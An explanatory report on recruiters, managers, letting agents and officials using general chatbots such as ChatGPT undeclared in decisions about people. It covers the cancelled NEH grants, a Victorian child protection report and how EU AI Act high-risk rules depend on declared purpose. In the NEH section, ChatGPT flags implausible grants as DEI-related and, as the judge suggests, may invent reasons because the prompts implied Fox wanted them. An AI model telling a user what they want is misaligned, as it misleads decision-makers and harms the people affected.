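# Undeclared use of general-purpose AI models in hiring, tenancy and credit decisions, and how to test for it

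## How a general-purpose model ends up in a decision about a person

The use of an AI model in a decision about someone's job, home or loan is undeclared when neither the company that built the model nor the organisation using it has recorded that purpose. A recruiter who pastes CVs into ChatGPT and asks whom to interview may be doing this, as may a letting agent or loan officer who uses it to assess applicants. The evidence that this happens is strongest for hiring and thin for tenancy and credit.

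A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI model that its developer built for many tasks. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such models with the task-specific systems that came before them. To build a task-specific system for lending, a developer might collect records of past borrowers, mark whether each one repaid, and train a program to reproduce those answers. The finished program can only predict repayment. A general-purpose language model learns from the text itself, by predicting missing or following words across a vast quantity of writing. It forms an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks nobody trained it to do. A user can switch the same model from translating a menu to grading a job application just by writing a different instruction,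 called a prompt.

A consequential decision gives or denies a person something important. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines the term to cover decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for or selection for something in seven areas, including employment, the lease or purchase of a home, and lending. The definition also covers prices and terms bad enough to shut a person out in practice, but excludes routine matters such as scheduling. As of May 2026, the law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delayed it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). UK data protection law uses a similar term, "significant decision", for a decision with a legal or equally serious effect on a person. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information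 Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers recruitment decisions likely to qualify in the *Introduction* to its work on automated recruitment.

The developer builds and releases the model. The deployer is the organisation or professional who uses an AI system at work. The affected person is the applicant, who may never learn that a model processed the application. EU law uses "provider" for whoever puts a model or system on the market under their own name, even if another firm built it. The definitions in the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also distinguish a general-purpose model from a general-purpose system, which is a product, such as a chatbot, that runs on the model and can serve many purposes.

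### Products, assistants and unapproved chatbots

A model can reach a decision about a person by several routes, and people often run them together.

Some companies sell products for screening applicants. According to RICS, the professional body for surveyors, tenant-screening products usually produce a risk score, a traffic-light indicator or a list of concerns, which the landlord or property manager then interprets. A gap in someone's rental history might be labelled "medium risk". The maker states in its sales material and instructions what the product is for, which in EU law is its intended purpose. The product may contain a general-purpose model, but its use for screening is still declared.

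Many employers have also approved a general assistant for office work. An agency might pay for a chatbot so that staff can draft letters and tidy meeting notes. If an employee later pastes in a stack of tenancy applications and asks for the best ones, the employer has approved the tool, but nobody has recorded this use.

Some staff use a chatbot that their employer has not approved, often through a free personal account. This is called shadow use, after "shadow IT", the older term for software that employees adopt without telling the IT department. It is common in office work generally. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global study with 48,000 respondents, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Of these, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. In the same study, 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's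 policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. These figures cover every kind of task and don't show how often the task was a decision about a person. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of 27 organisations in critical infrastructure, participants described people typing into public chat tools and reported no unapproved AI agents acting on their own.

Shadow use and undeclared use overlap, but neither contains the other. Shadow use depends on whether the employer has given permission, while undeclared use depends on what the developer and the deployer have on record. The owner of a small agency who sorts applicants with a chatbot needs no one's approval, so this is not shadow use, but it is undeclared if the owner has never recorded it as one of the chatbot's purposes. The same is true of the employee with the approved assistant, if a manager knows about the sorting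 and doesn't mind. An employee who takes out a private subscription to a tenant-screening product is using a tool with a declared purpose, but this is still shadow use. A deployer can also declare a use that the developer never had in mind, for instance by listing "shortlisting applicants" in its own register of AI systems.

Whether a use counts as shadow use can depend on workplace rules. The Habitat Group, a US publisher for landlords, offers sample wording for a staff policy that bars employees from using chatbots for tenant selection unless they have clearance. If an agency adopts that wording, an employee who asks a chatbot to pick tenants without clearance is engaging in shadow use. The same request is harder to classify at an agency with no policy, though it is just as undeclared.

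### Forty applications for one flat

The following example is invented but plausible, although the evidence on letting agents is slight. Letting Agent Today's *Letting agents very wary of AI* (2025) reports a supplier's survey of 132 agents, in which 27% used AI at least to some extent. Tenant screening was the second most common use, after marketing. In that survey, "AI" could equally mean a screening product or a chatbot.

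A letting agent has 40 applications for one flat and an afternoon to deal with them. The agent uses a chatbot to work through them in stages, and the model plays a different role in the decision at each stage.

| What the agent puts in | What comes out | Decision role |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the flat, the rent and the landlord's wishes | A list of requirements for a good tenant | Setting criteria |
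| The 40 files, with forms, payslips and references | A paragraph on each applicant, with concerns flagged | Summarising |
| The requirements and the paragraphs | A number from 0 to 100 for each applicant | Scoring |
| The numbers | The best five names, in order | Ranking |
| A request to answer everyone | An offer to the first name and refusals to the rest | Deciding |

Suppose one of the 40 applicants lived with her parents last year. She earns enough for the rent, and her previous landlord wrote her a warm reference.

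When the model sets the criteria, it has no information about any applicant. Its list of requirements includes two years of continuous renting, which the landlord never asked for. The agent could delete that line in a few seconds, and this is the easiest point in the process to catch a problem. But the list looks sensible, so the agent leaves it unchanged. The applicant is now at a disadvantage before the agent or the model has read her file. Professional recruiters seem to work in much the same way, judging by the 22 interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026).

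Summarising turns several pages per applicant into a paragraph. Hers mentions the gap in her rental history and leaves out the reference. An agent who reads only the summaries still forms an opinion of every applicant, but bases it on facts the model selected. If the model also flags concerns, it adds judgements such as "unstable rental history". The Colorado law exempts the use of a tool to summarise or organise information for human review, so long as the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the decision. Asking for a summary "with any concerns flagged" probably falls outside that exemption.

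A short prompt is enough to make a general-purpose model reduce an application to a single score. The test prompt in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rental applicant in seven short points, including an income of $60,000, a credit score of 680 and no missed rent in five years. It then asks for a rating from 0, "definitely reject", to 100, "definitely approve", and tells the model to return only the number. A researcher wrote this prompt, but any letting agent could write it. If this applicant scored 68 and another scored 74, the agent could overrule either score, but would have to go back to the files to find a reason because the model returned only a number.

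When a model ranks applicants, the agent sees only the top of the list. If the agent asks for the best five of 40, an applicant ranked ninth is left out. The agent may then read all five files in full, phone the referees and choose the person ranked third. A human has made the final choice, but no human has compared the ninth applicant with anyone else. By a crude measure, the model has also done more of the narrowing than the agent, because it cut the field by a factor of eight and the agent cut it by a factor of five.

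In the deciding role, the model's output takes effect without a person weighing it. If the agent has the chatbot write an offer to the first name and refusals to the other 39, and sends them all unread, the claim that a human made the final choice is false. That claim could be true at every earlier stage, so it is a poor guide to how much the model contributed. Products with a declared purpose can also play the deciding role. Fortune (2024) described a management company that rejected a renter after a check by the screening service SafeRent. She appealed with references showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time, and the company replied that it took no appeals and could not override the result.

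The list of five is a ranking for the applicants on it, but it is a decision for the 35 left off if nobody opens their files. The UK regulator, the ICO, has seen this problem with recruitment tools. Its *Key findings* describe a tension between hiring efficiently and involving people meaningfully in each decision, about each candidate and at each stage. The tension was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people. During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers that it thought were likely to be using automated recruitment tools. Most of them thought it unlikely that the rules on automated decisions applied to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions. Shortlisting was a particular weak point, according to *When the computer says no*, by the law firm Blake Morgan. Because the ICO chose employers it already suspected, the 16 out of 37 is weak evidence about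 employers in general. But the findings show that organisations can misjudge the role their own software plays, even when they bought it for recruitment and could describe it to a regulator.

### Testing a model and testing a use

The usual way to find out whether software treats applicants well is use-based testing, which tests the software for the job it will do and begins only once somebody has declared a particular use. Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make it work for task-specific systems: the test has an obvious target because the system has one task, it has a proper scope because the tester knows what kind of information will go in, and other testers can reproduce its results. For a tenant-screening product, a tester could run the product on past tenancies that the developer kept out of the training data and compare its predictions with what the tenants did. The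 tester could also check whether the product turns down some groups more often than others.

A general-purpose model offers no such target, so developers and researchers test its general behaviour with large sets of questions, often multiple-choice, on reasoning, language or bias. Wang and colleagues argue that results like these are often only tenuously linked to performance on a real task. They add that the same model can behave very differently depending on the prompt and on later adjustments, even when the task looks the same. A good score on questions about stereotypes would not show whether a model marks down rental applicants for having lived with their parents for a year, or whether the mark changes with the applicant's surname.

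They conclude that testing a model apart from its uses cannot adequately reveal concrete harms. That is a little too strong if it means that a tester must wait for a declaration. The rental prompt above is a counterexample, since its author made up a plausible use and measured what general models did with it. Such a test gives evidence about decisions on people, but the tester can't know whether any real letting agent writes a similar prompt, supplies similar files or gives similar weight to the score.

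When nobody declares a use, it is unclear who should test it. A landlord or regulator can ask the maker of a screening product for test results. In the letting agent's case, the developer released a model for general use and may never learn that it was used on applications for a flat. The agency, if it paid for the chatbot at all, wanted help with its letters. Only the agent knows how the chatbot was used, and an agent with 40 applications for one flat has no particular reason to think it needs testing.

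## What the evidence shows about undeclared use

Organisations rarely have a record of what their staff type into a chatbot, so researchers mostly have to ask them. Two résumé companies have polled managers about decisions on their existing staff, and university researchers have interviewed recruiters about hiring. There is one small survey about letting agents, run by a supplier, and there seems to be no direct evidence about loan officers. The best-documented cases come from outside these sectors. A US court and an Australian privacy regulator each reconstructed how public employees had used ChatGPT in work that affected people's funding or a child's safety. The evidence shows that people use general chatbots in consequential decisions without telling those responsible, but it gives no reliable figure for how often.

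### What managers say about their own staff

Journalists and lawyers have quoted *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a June 2025 survey commissioned by Resume Builder, a company in the résumé business. The polling platform Pollfish surveyed 1,342 full-time US managers online. About 65% said they used AI tools at work, and 94% of that group used them to make decisions about the people who report to them. That is 61% of all the managers surveyed, or roughly 820 people. Resume Builder's percentages for particular decisions, shown in the middle column of the table, apply only to these 820. The last column multiplies them by 61% to give the share of all the managers surveyed.

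| What managers said they used AI for | Share of those using AI for decisions about staff | Share of all 1,342 managers |
|---|---|---|
| Determining raises | 78% | about 48% |
| Determining promotions | 77% | about 47% |
| Determining layoffs | 66% | about 40% |
| Determining terminations | 64% | about 39% |
| Letting AI decide without human input, often or all the time | 21% | about 13% |

The "half of managers" in the survey's title is therefore about right for promotions and too high for firings. CBS News' *AI could determine whether you get hired or fired* went further, giving the 94% as a share of all managers and adding hiring to the list of decisions. Resume Builder's results concern only people who already have a job, so they are at best indirect evidence about job applicants.

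It is also unclear what the managers meant by using AI. Axios, in *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds*, noted that they could have been organising data for performance reviews, where the model only summarises, or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next, where it comes close to deciding. A manager who asked a chatbot what similar jobs pay before granting a raise could also have answered yes. Many may have had drafting in mind, since 97% also used AI to create training materials and 94% to build development plans.

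When asked about final decisions, 21% of the managers said they let AI decide without human input often or all the time, and another 24% said they did so sometimes. The published results don't connect these answers to particular decisions, so we can't tell whether the software was choosing a training course or choosing whom to fire. Nearly all the managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with an AI recommendation. This seems inconsistent with leaving the decision to the software, since managers would have to read a recommendation to disagree with it.

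Pollfish surveyed only managers aged 25 or over, with a household income of at least $75,000, at least a two-year college degree and a job at a company with more than 11 employees. That leaves out the smallest businesses, where an owner might sort applicants alone and without oversight. Managers who fill in online polls may also be more comfortable with software than those who don't. Resume Builder also benefits from the publicity that striking figures attract. Its figures could still be right, but they need support from a source with less to gain.

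The survey is more useful for showing which tools managers rely on. ChatGPT was the main tool for 53% of the managers who used AI, Microsoft's Copilot for 29% and Google's Gemini for 16%. Only 3% mainly used anything else. The employment-law blog Law and the Workplace reasonably concluded that most were using general chatbots rather than products for managing employees. It also suggested that employers may not realise how common this is. Yet a majority of the managers told Resume Builder that their company encouraged them to use AI in managing people. If so, much of this is not shadow use, though it could still be undeclared.

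A newer survey, ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), doesn't solve these problems, because it included only managers who already used AI for decisions about their staff. Pollfish polled 1,000 such US managers in July 2026, all at companies with more than 500 employees. Of these, 59% used AI to help decide layoffs, and 43% had at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review. The 59% reflects which tasks these managers use AI for, not how many managers use AI at all. For the same reason, comparing it with the 2025 figures can't show a trend.

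The 2026 survey had better questions about what went into the decision. Among managers who used AI for layoffs, 31% had it consider sick days or medical leave, and 14% had it consider age. Of all the managers, 23% said their company had not tested the AI for bias, and 35% did not know. Companies were split on whether to encourage the practice, with 47% in favour and 45% not. ResumeTemplates.com is in the same business as Resume Builder, and its results again concern existing staff.

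### Recruiters and ChatGPT

For hiring, the most informative source is a set of interviews that Surati and colleagues at New York University held with 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. The researchers searched LinkedIn for active job adverts and messaged 560 people who worked in recruitment or helped to run a small business. Participants had to report using generative AI in hiring, in their current job or one they had left within the previous eight months. Of the 560 people contacted, 41 expressed interest and 19 (3.4%) took part. The other three participants came through an acquaintance and referrals. The interviews lasted about an hour, and the interviewers treated AI use as normal in some questions so that people would talk about it freely.

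Fourteen of the 22 list ChatGPT among the tools they used. The true number is at least 15, because a recruiter whose entry lists only Copilot, LinkedIn and an internal system described asking ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description. She called the number "a helpful tip". In the terms of the letting example, ChatGPT was scoring her applicants. But the list doesn't show what people used each tool for, and some of the 14 may only have used ChatGPT to write job adverts.

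One chief executive had ChatGPT draw up a shortlist of applicants. It included someone she had been reluctant to hire because a member of her team already knew the person. The applicant did well on a take-home assessment and got the job, which the chief executive took as a sign that ChatGPT was "not biased". One good result can't show that, because she had no way of knowing whom ChatGPT had left off the list or whether the same application would have made it under a different name.

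More often, AI shaped the material that recruiters used to judge people. One recruitment director had Gemini transcribe a conversation with the hiring manager, pick out its themes, and turn them into interview questions and scoring guides. He said his team had little to do after that. He also told the researchers, "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring". Another recruiter put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. The full transcripts were available, but he said people very rarely went back to them.

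Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" in this process because it frames the options, while recruiters make the final choice and feel in control of it. The interviews are good evidence of this framing, since the recruiters described it in detail and did not seem to think it reflected badly on them. But the interviews cannot show how much the framing changed who got hired. That would require a comparison with hiring decisions made without AI, or an experiment in which researchers vary the AI's advice and observe what people do.

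Some of the most alarming quotations from the study are not about general chatbots. One recruiter, who used a dedicated recruitment service, said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates that an AI agent had approved. Another left the first screening of applicants to her office's internal tool and saw no need to double-check the results. In both cases the employer had probably chosen the software for the task, so the quotations are evidence of how readily people trust AI, but not of undeclared use.

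The interviews also do not prove that anyone was using AI without permission. Several participants described the opposite. One said her company was asking staff to use AI, and another said that using it to be more productive would be a corporate goal the following year. The chief executive with the ChatGPT shortlist had a colleague pressing her for a company account. Three participants withheld details of their work because of company policies, which could mean that they had something to hide or simply that their employers value confidentiality. The researchers would have needed the employers' policies and records to classify any of these uses as shadow or undeclared use, but the study relied on interviews.

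The "14 of 22" figure also doesn't show that 64% of recruiters use ChatGPT. The researchers set out to interview people who used generative AI, so recruiters who don't use it could not be included. Even among users, the sample could be skewed in either direction. Recruiters who hide their use from an employer have good reason to ignore a stranger's message about it, while enthusiasts may be keen to talk.

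The recruiters did give a reason to expect more of this. Applicants now use AI to apply for more jobs and to tailor their résumés to each advert, and the recruiters said this left them with many irrelevant or suspiciously perfect applications. Many felt they needed AI to filter the applications. A small employer who gets 300 applications and has no screening product can filter them with a chatbot in an afternoon.

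### Letting agents and lenders

No comparable interviews with letting agents, landlords or loan officers seem to exist. The closest evidence for housing is the supplier's survey of 132 letting agents, of whom 27%, or about 36, used AI. Probably fewer had used it to screen tenants, and some or all of those may have meant a commercial screening product. The number who had asked a general chatbot about an applicant might be two dozen or zero.

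Other material on housing is easy to mistake for evidence of this use. The Habitat Group's sample staff rule shows that somebody expected the problem, and the test with an invented renter shows what rating a letting agent would get from a model. Neither shows that such use has occurred. Screening products such as SafeRent have caused harm, but counting it here would greatly overstate the evidence on chatbots.

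This problem is worse in lending because lenders have used statistical scoring for decades, so a bank that reports using AI in credit decisions may well mean a system of that kind. There seems to be no public survey, interview study or official finding about loan officers, brokers or small lenders who ask a general chatbot to assess a borrower. A useful survey would have to distinguish between credit-scoring models, commercial products that contain a general-purpose model, and chatbots that staff open in a browser.

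It is still likely that some letting agents and loan officers use AI without declaring it, because regular use is common in office work generally and often concealed. A letting agent's work also resembles a recruiter's, with many applicants for one place, files full of prose and little time to read them. The inference is weaker for loans, because most lenders already have a score for each borrower and much of what they need to know is a number. A chatbot would be more useful where the file is mostly text, as when a small business submits a plan along with its accounts.

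The biggest gap in the evidence is on private landlords with one or two properties. They have no employer to approve an AI tool and no IT department to log its use, and a poll of employees would miss them. Small lenders may be almost as hard to study.

### The prompt behind the cancelled humanities grants

Two official inquiries, neither of them about hiring, tenancy or credit, show the process in more detail than any interview because the investigators could obtain documents and compare them with what people said.

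In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and other humanities organisations. Several groups of grantees sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what had happened.

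President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each Biden-era grant's connection with DEI as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit under the President, then took over. According to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), Nate Cavanaugh led the team and Justin Fox did most of its work at the NEH. Neither had any experience of awarding grants or judging humanities research. Fox first searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot". He then asked ChatGPT for reasons to cancel grants that the staff had not connected with DEI.

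For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The full instruction appears in court exhibits described by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued (ACLS, 2026). Fox told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, begin with "Yes." or "No.", add a brief explanation, and avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". The ban on those phrases suggests that Fox had seen earlier answers and wanted tidier ones.

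Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He also did not give it the grant applications, which neither man had read. The words "at all" made the question too broad, because almost any humanities project relates in some way to a group of people, a culture or an identity. "Yes" was therefore often a defensible answer, and the question should not have been used to decide anything.

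ACLS counts 1,162 grant descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT. It is less certain how many received a "yes". Particle.news' *Court Filings Show DOGE Used ChatGPT to Purge NEH Grants* reports 1,057 of 1,163, and the extra grant in that total may be the spreadsheet's header row. A wire story on TribLive also gives 1,057, but as the number of grants that the DOGE team flagged in its first spreadsheet, before it added hundreds more. If all those flags came from ChatGPT, it answered "yes" for 91% of the grants.

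Many of the answers were absurd. McMahon describes a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, which ChatGPT connected with DEI because the writings gave insight into Jewish thought. ChatGPT also flagged a history of how the plastics industry changed building codes, and a plan to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, the latter on the grounds that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT assessed 11 grants for heating and ventilation equipment and flagged two. The stated reason for one, at a museum in Vermont, was that it addressed environmental sustainability. The 11 descriptions differed, so this is not a clean test of consistency, but a clear definition of DEI would probably have prevented both flags.

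ChatGPT seems to have played a limited role in the grant cancellations. Its "yes" gave DOGE a reason to cancel a grant, but its "no" did little to protect one. About 1,477 grants ended up on DOGE's lists for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. If ChatGPT did answer "yes" 1,057 times, it answered "no" for 105 grants, and at least 65 of those must have lost their funding anyway. According to an email from the time, Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare any project whose listed reason itself made clear that it had no DEI component, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

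DOGE staff wrote and sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name. He testified that nobody had told him about ChatGPT and that he did not consider AI a suitable tool for choosing which grants to end. The letter that McMahon reproduces refers to the President's agenda but mentions neither ChatGPT nor the DEI ratings, so its recipient could not have learned from it how the government had chosen the grant for cancellation.

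The court didn't learn of it at first either. The government produced 27 documents as its official record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. ChatGPT's role emerged only after the judge ruled that record incomplete and ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, that was in January 2026, eight months after the grantees sued.

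On May 7, 2026, the judge ruled for the grantees on three grounds. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing particular viewpoints, which she called "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination" (PBS News, *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). She also found that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by sorting grants by characteristics such as race, sex and religion, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. A permanent injunction requires the government to rescind the cancellations.

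None of these grounds makes it unlawful to consult ChatGPT, but officials can't escape responsibility by pointing to the software. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, by the law firm Feldesman, quotes a passage in which the judge held that using AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor gives the government a free hand to engage in it. She also suggested that ChatGPT might have invented reasons because the repeated requests implied that Fox wanted them. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested it in the case.

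The government appealed on July 6, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. In a message to members, ACLS (2026) urged grantees to keep applying for reinstatement because the ruling remained in force during the appeal.

### The child protection report in Victoria

The second inquiry concerned a child protection worker's report about a young child in the Australian state of Victoria. The report was meant to help the Children's Court decide whether the child needed protection. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. In 2024, the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, which found that the worker had used ChatGPT to help write the report.

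The father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes. The report mentioned this, but elsewhere it cited the same doll in the parents' favour, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. A team manager reviewed the report, signed it off and sent it to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the report's odd language and weak assessment of risk, suspected that ChatGPT had been used, and reported the concern. The department withdrew the report and submitted another. OVIC concluded that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

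ChatGPT drafted the report but did not decide where the child would live. Even so, the draft included an assessment of the parents that could have influenced a court. A manager reviewed and signed the report. Organisations rely on this kind of safeguard, but it failed here because nothing prompted the manager to read the report as a machine's work.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names while showing them how to use it. OVIC could not see the prompts, but decided on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other personal details. One reason was that someone using ChatGPT to save time was unlikely to have removed every name and put them all back afterwards. The practice had been common knowledge in the team for at least three or four months. None of the colleagues admitted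 doing the same.

The department then had senior staff review all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. They found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 cases, including in court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The signs included American spelling, unusually sophisticated language and glowing descriptions of parents. The reviewers found no other file in which the suspected use had the same potential to distort the assessment of risk.

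Those 100 files are suspected cases. The reviewers sometimes disagreed, and they often couldn't tell whether bad writing came from ChatGPT or from a unit whose work was already causing concern. The true number could be much lower or higher than 100. If the reviewers wrongly flagged one in ten of the files on which staff hadn't used ChatGPT and caught eight in ten of the others, the true number would be about 29. If they never flagged a file wrongly but missed half of the real cases, it would be 200. Nobody measured the reviewers' accuracy, so it isn't possible to tell from the data which figure is closer.

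The department also checked its computer logs for July to December 2023 and found that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, or almost 13%, had opened the ChatGPT website on a work device. The logs recorded visits but not what anyone typed, so they don't distinguish employees who were curious or wanted help with a spreadsheet from those who were assessing families. They also exclude visits from personal phones. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed the 900 employees to ask for examples of constructive and safe use. Ten replied, mentioning uses such as translation, essay writing and an Outlook macro. Asking staff to describe their chatbot use is unlikely to reveal the cases that matter most.

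OVIC found that the department had seriously breached its duties to keep personal information accurate and secure. The department had pointed to its general policy on acceptable use of technology and said the worker had broken parts of it, but it had no specific rules on generative AI at the time. OVIC ordered it to tell child protection staff not to use generative AI tools for their work, and to block 15 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, by November 5, 2024. The department also had to watch for new tools and block them, and report four times on how well the measures were working.

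The last of these reports was due on September 3, 2026, and the blocking requirement ended on November 5, 2026. OVIC's investigation report dates from September 2024, so it can't show whether the blocks worked or whether the department has kept them since the requirement ended. The order covered only child protection staff. Blocking websites on the department's network would not stop someone from using a phone, so a fall in visits to the listed sites would be poor evidence that people had stopped using chatbots.

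Neither organisation found its case by looking for it. In Victoria a lawyer happened to read a report closely, and in the United States it took a lawsuit and a judge who refused to accept the official record. Rejected tenants and borrowers have little reason to suspect AI and may not have the money to sue, and a small letting agency has no in-house lawyer to check its paperwork. The lack of similar cases in tenancy and credit is therefore weak evidence that undeclared use is rare there.

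### What a sound estimate would need

A sound estimate has to start from a list of people who make these decisions, whether or not they use AI. For letting agents, the list could be a trade body's membership, and for loan officers, a licensing register where one exists. Private landlords are harder to find, though some places keep registers of rented homes. Researchers would draw names at random and work hard to get answers from most of them, because with a response rate as low as the recruiter study's 3.4%, the people who respond could differ too much from those who don't.

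Researchers would also have to choose whether to count the people who use chatbots or the applications that go through them. Many letting agents may have asked a chatbot about an applicant at least once, even if very few applications go through one. Or a few busy agencies could use a chatbot every day and account for a large share of applications. The share of applications matters more to applicants. Researchers could estimate it by asking each person about the last vacancy they filled or the last loan they decided, then giving more weight to people who make more decisions.

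The survey questions would need to be concrete, because "Do you use AI to decide?" would invite the same confusion that makes the Resume Builder figures unreliable. It would be better to ask which tool the person opened, what they entered, and whether they got back a list of requirements, a summary, a score, a ranking or a finished reply. The survey should also ask separately whether the employer had approved the tool and whether anyone had recorded this use, since both answers are needed to distinguish shadow use from undeclared use.

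People may still lie, especially if their employer forbids the practice. Survey researchers have a method for this called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't show that the person has used a chatbot. If 10% of people have used one in this way, about 55% will answer "yes", 50% because of the coin and 5% (a tenth of the other half) because it is true. To estimate the true percentage, the researcher subtracts 50 from the percentage who answered "yes" and doubles the remainder.

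The protection requires a much larger sample, because the coin adds noise. To estimate a true rate of 10% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, a direct question needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² people, or about 860. The coin method needs about 9,500. To compare hiring, tenancy and credit with the same precision, a survey would need that many people in each. A smaller survey could ask most people the direct question and use the coin with a smaller group, to estimate roughly how much the direct question misses.

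Researchers should also check some of the answers against records, since the answers rely on memory. ChatGPT keeps a history of prompts and replies that the account holder can open, so researchers could ask volunteers to remove applicants' details and then go through recent exchanges with them. Developers' usage data could also help, although it would not show who was really making a decision. If researchers look for signs of AI in documents, as the Victorian reviewers did, they should first test the method on files whose origin they know, so that they can correct for its errors.

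All of this would cost far more than an online poll. A sensible first step would be to repeat the New York University interviews with letting agents, landlords and loan officers, including some who say they never use AI. The interviews would show what people in these jobs ask a chatbot to do, which researchers need to know before they can write survey questions about it. They would not show what percentage of people use one.

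## Why rules tied to a declared use miss it

Laws that require testing usually apply when a company states that its software is for a purpose on a list of sensitive uses. The company must then test the software for that use. Suppose a firm sells a program for sorting CVs, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as an example of a high-risk use. The firm's website and manual describe the program as a recruitment tool, and recruitment is on the EU AI Act's list. Once the relevant rules apply, the firm will have to check its data for bias and show that the program is accurate enough before selling it. If a recruiter asks ChatGPT to sort the same CVs, the applicants may face the same risk, but nobody has to test ChatGPT for recruitment because nobody has declared that as its purpose.

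### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. For software used in decisions about people, Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on whether a system's intended purpose includes one of those uses. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose. The provider makes the assessment itself before putting the system on the market, so it can't wait to see how customers use it.

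Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording, which refers to the provider's instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A regulator therefore determines a system's purpose from what the provider has written about it, and the listed documents do not include customers' prompts.

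Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. Sorting CVs with a chatbot fits this definition if the developer has excluded hiring. But the definition does little to help applicants, because Article 9 requires providers to consider such misuse in their risk management only if the system is already classed as high-risk. A developer could predict that recruiters will use its chatbot to sort CVs and still have no duty under Article 9 to test for it.

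Legislators can write a rule that doesn't depend on a declared purpose, as the EU has done. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A similar rule for hiring would be harder to apply, because bias in a ranking usually shows up only across many applications, whereas a tester can tell what an image shows by looking at it.

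The Act also sets duties for general-purpose models based on what a model can do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable models. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Biased decisions about applicants are not among the four, though developers must also look for other risks that could spread widely, which might include discrimination.

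### Jobs, loans and homes

The employment entry in Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. In its draft, the European Commission reads this entry broadly, so a system can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, as long as the system appreciably influences that choice. The draft's examples are quite close to the roles a chatbot can play in these decisions.

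| Decision role | How the draft treats a system intended for this role in recruitment |
|---|---|
| Setting criteria | High-risk if the system chooses the qualifications; exempt if it only writes up those a recruiter has chosen |
| Summarising | Exempt if it only organises facts; high-risk if it assesses how well a candidate fits the job |
| Scoring | High-risk |
| Ranking | High-risk, even if recruiters can override it |
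| Deciding | High-risk |

On this reading, the employment entry would classify most of what recruiters ask chatbots to do as high-risk, but only if a provider declared it as an intended purpose.

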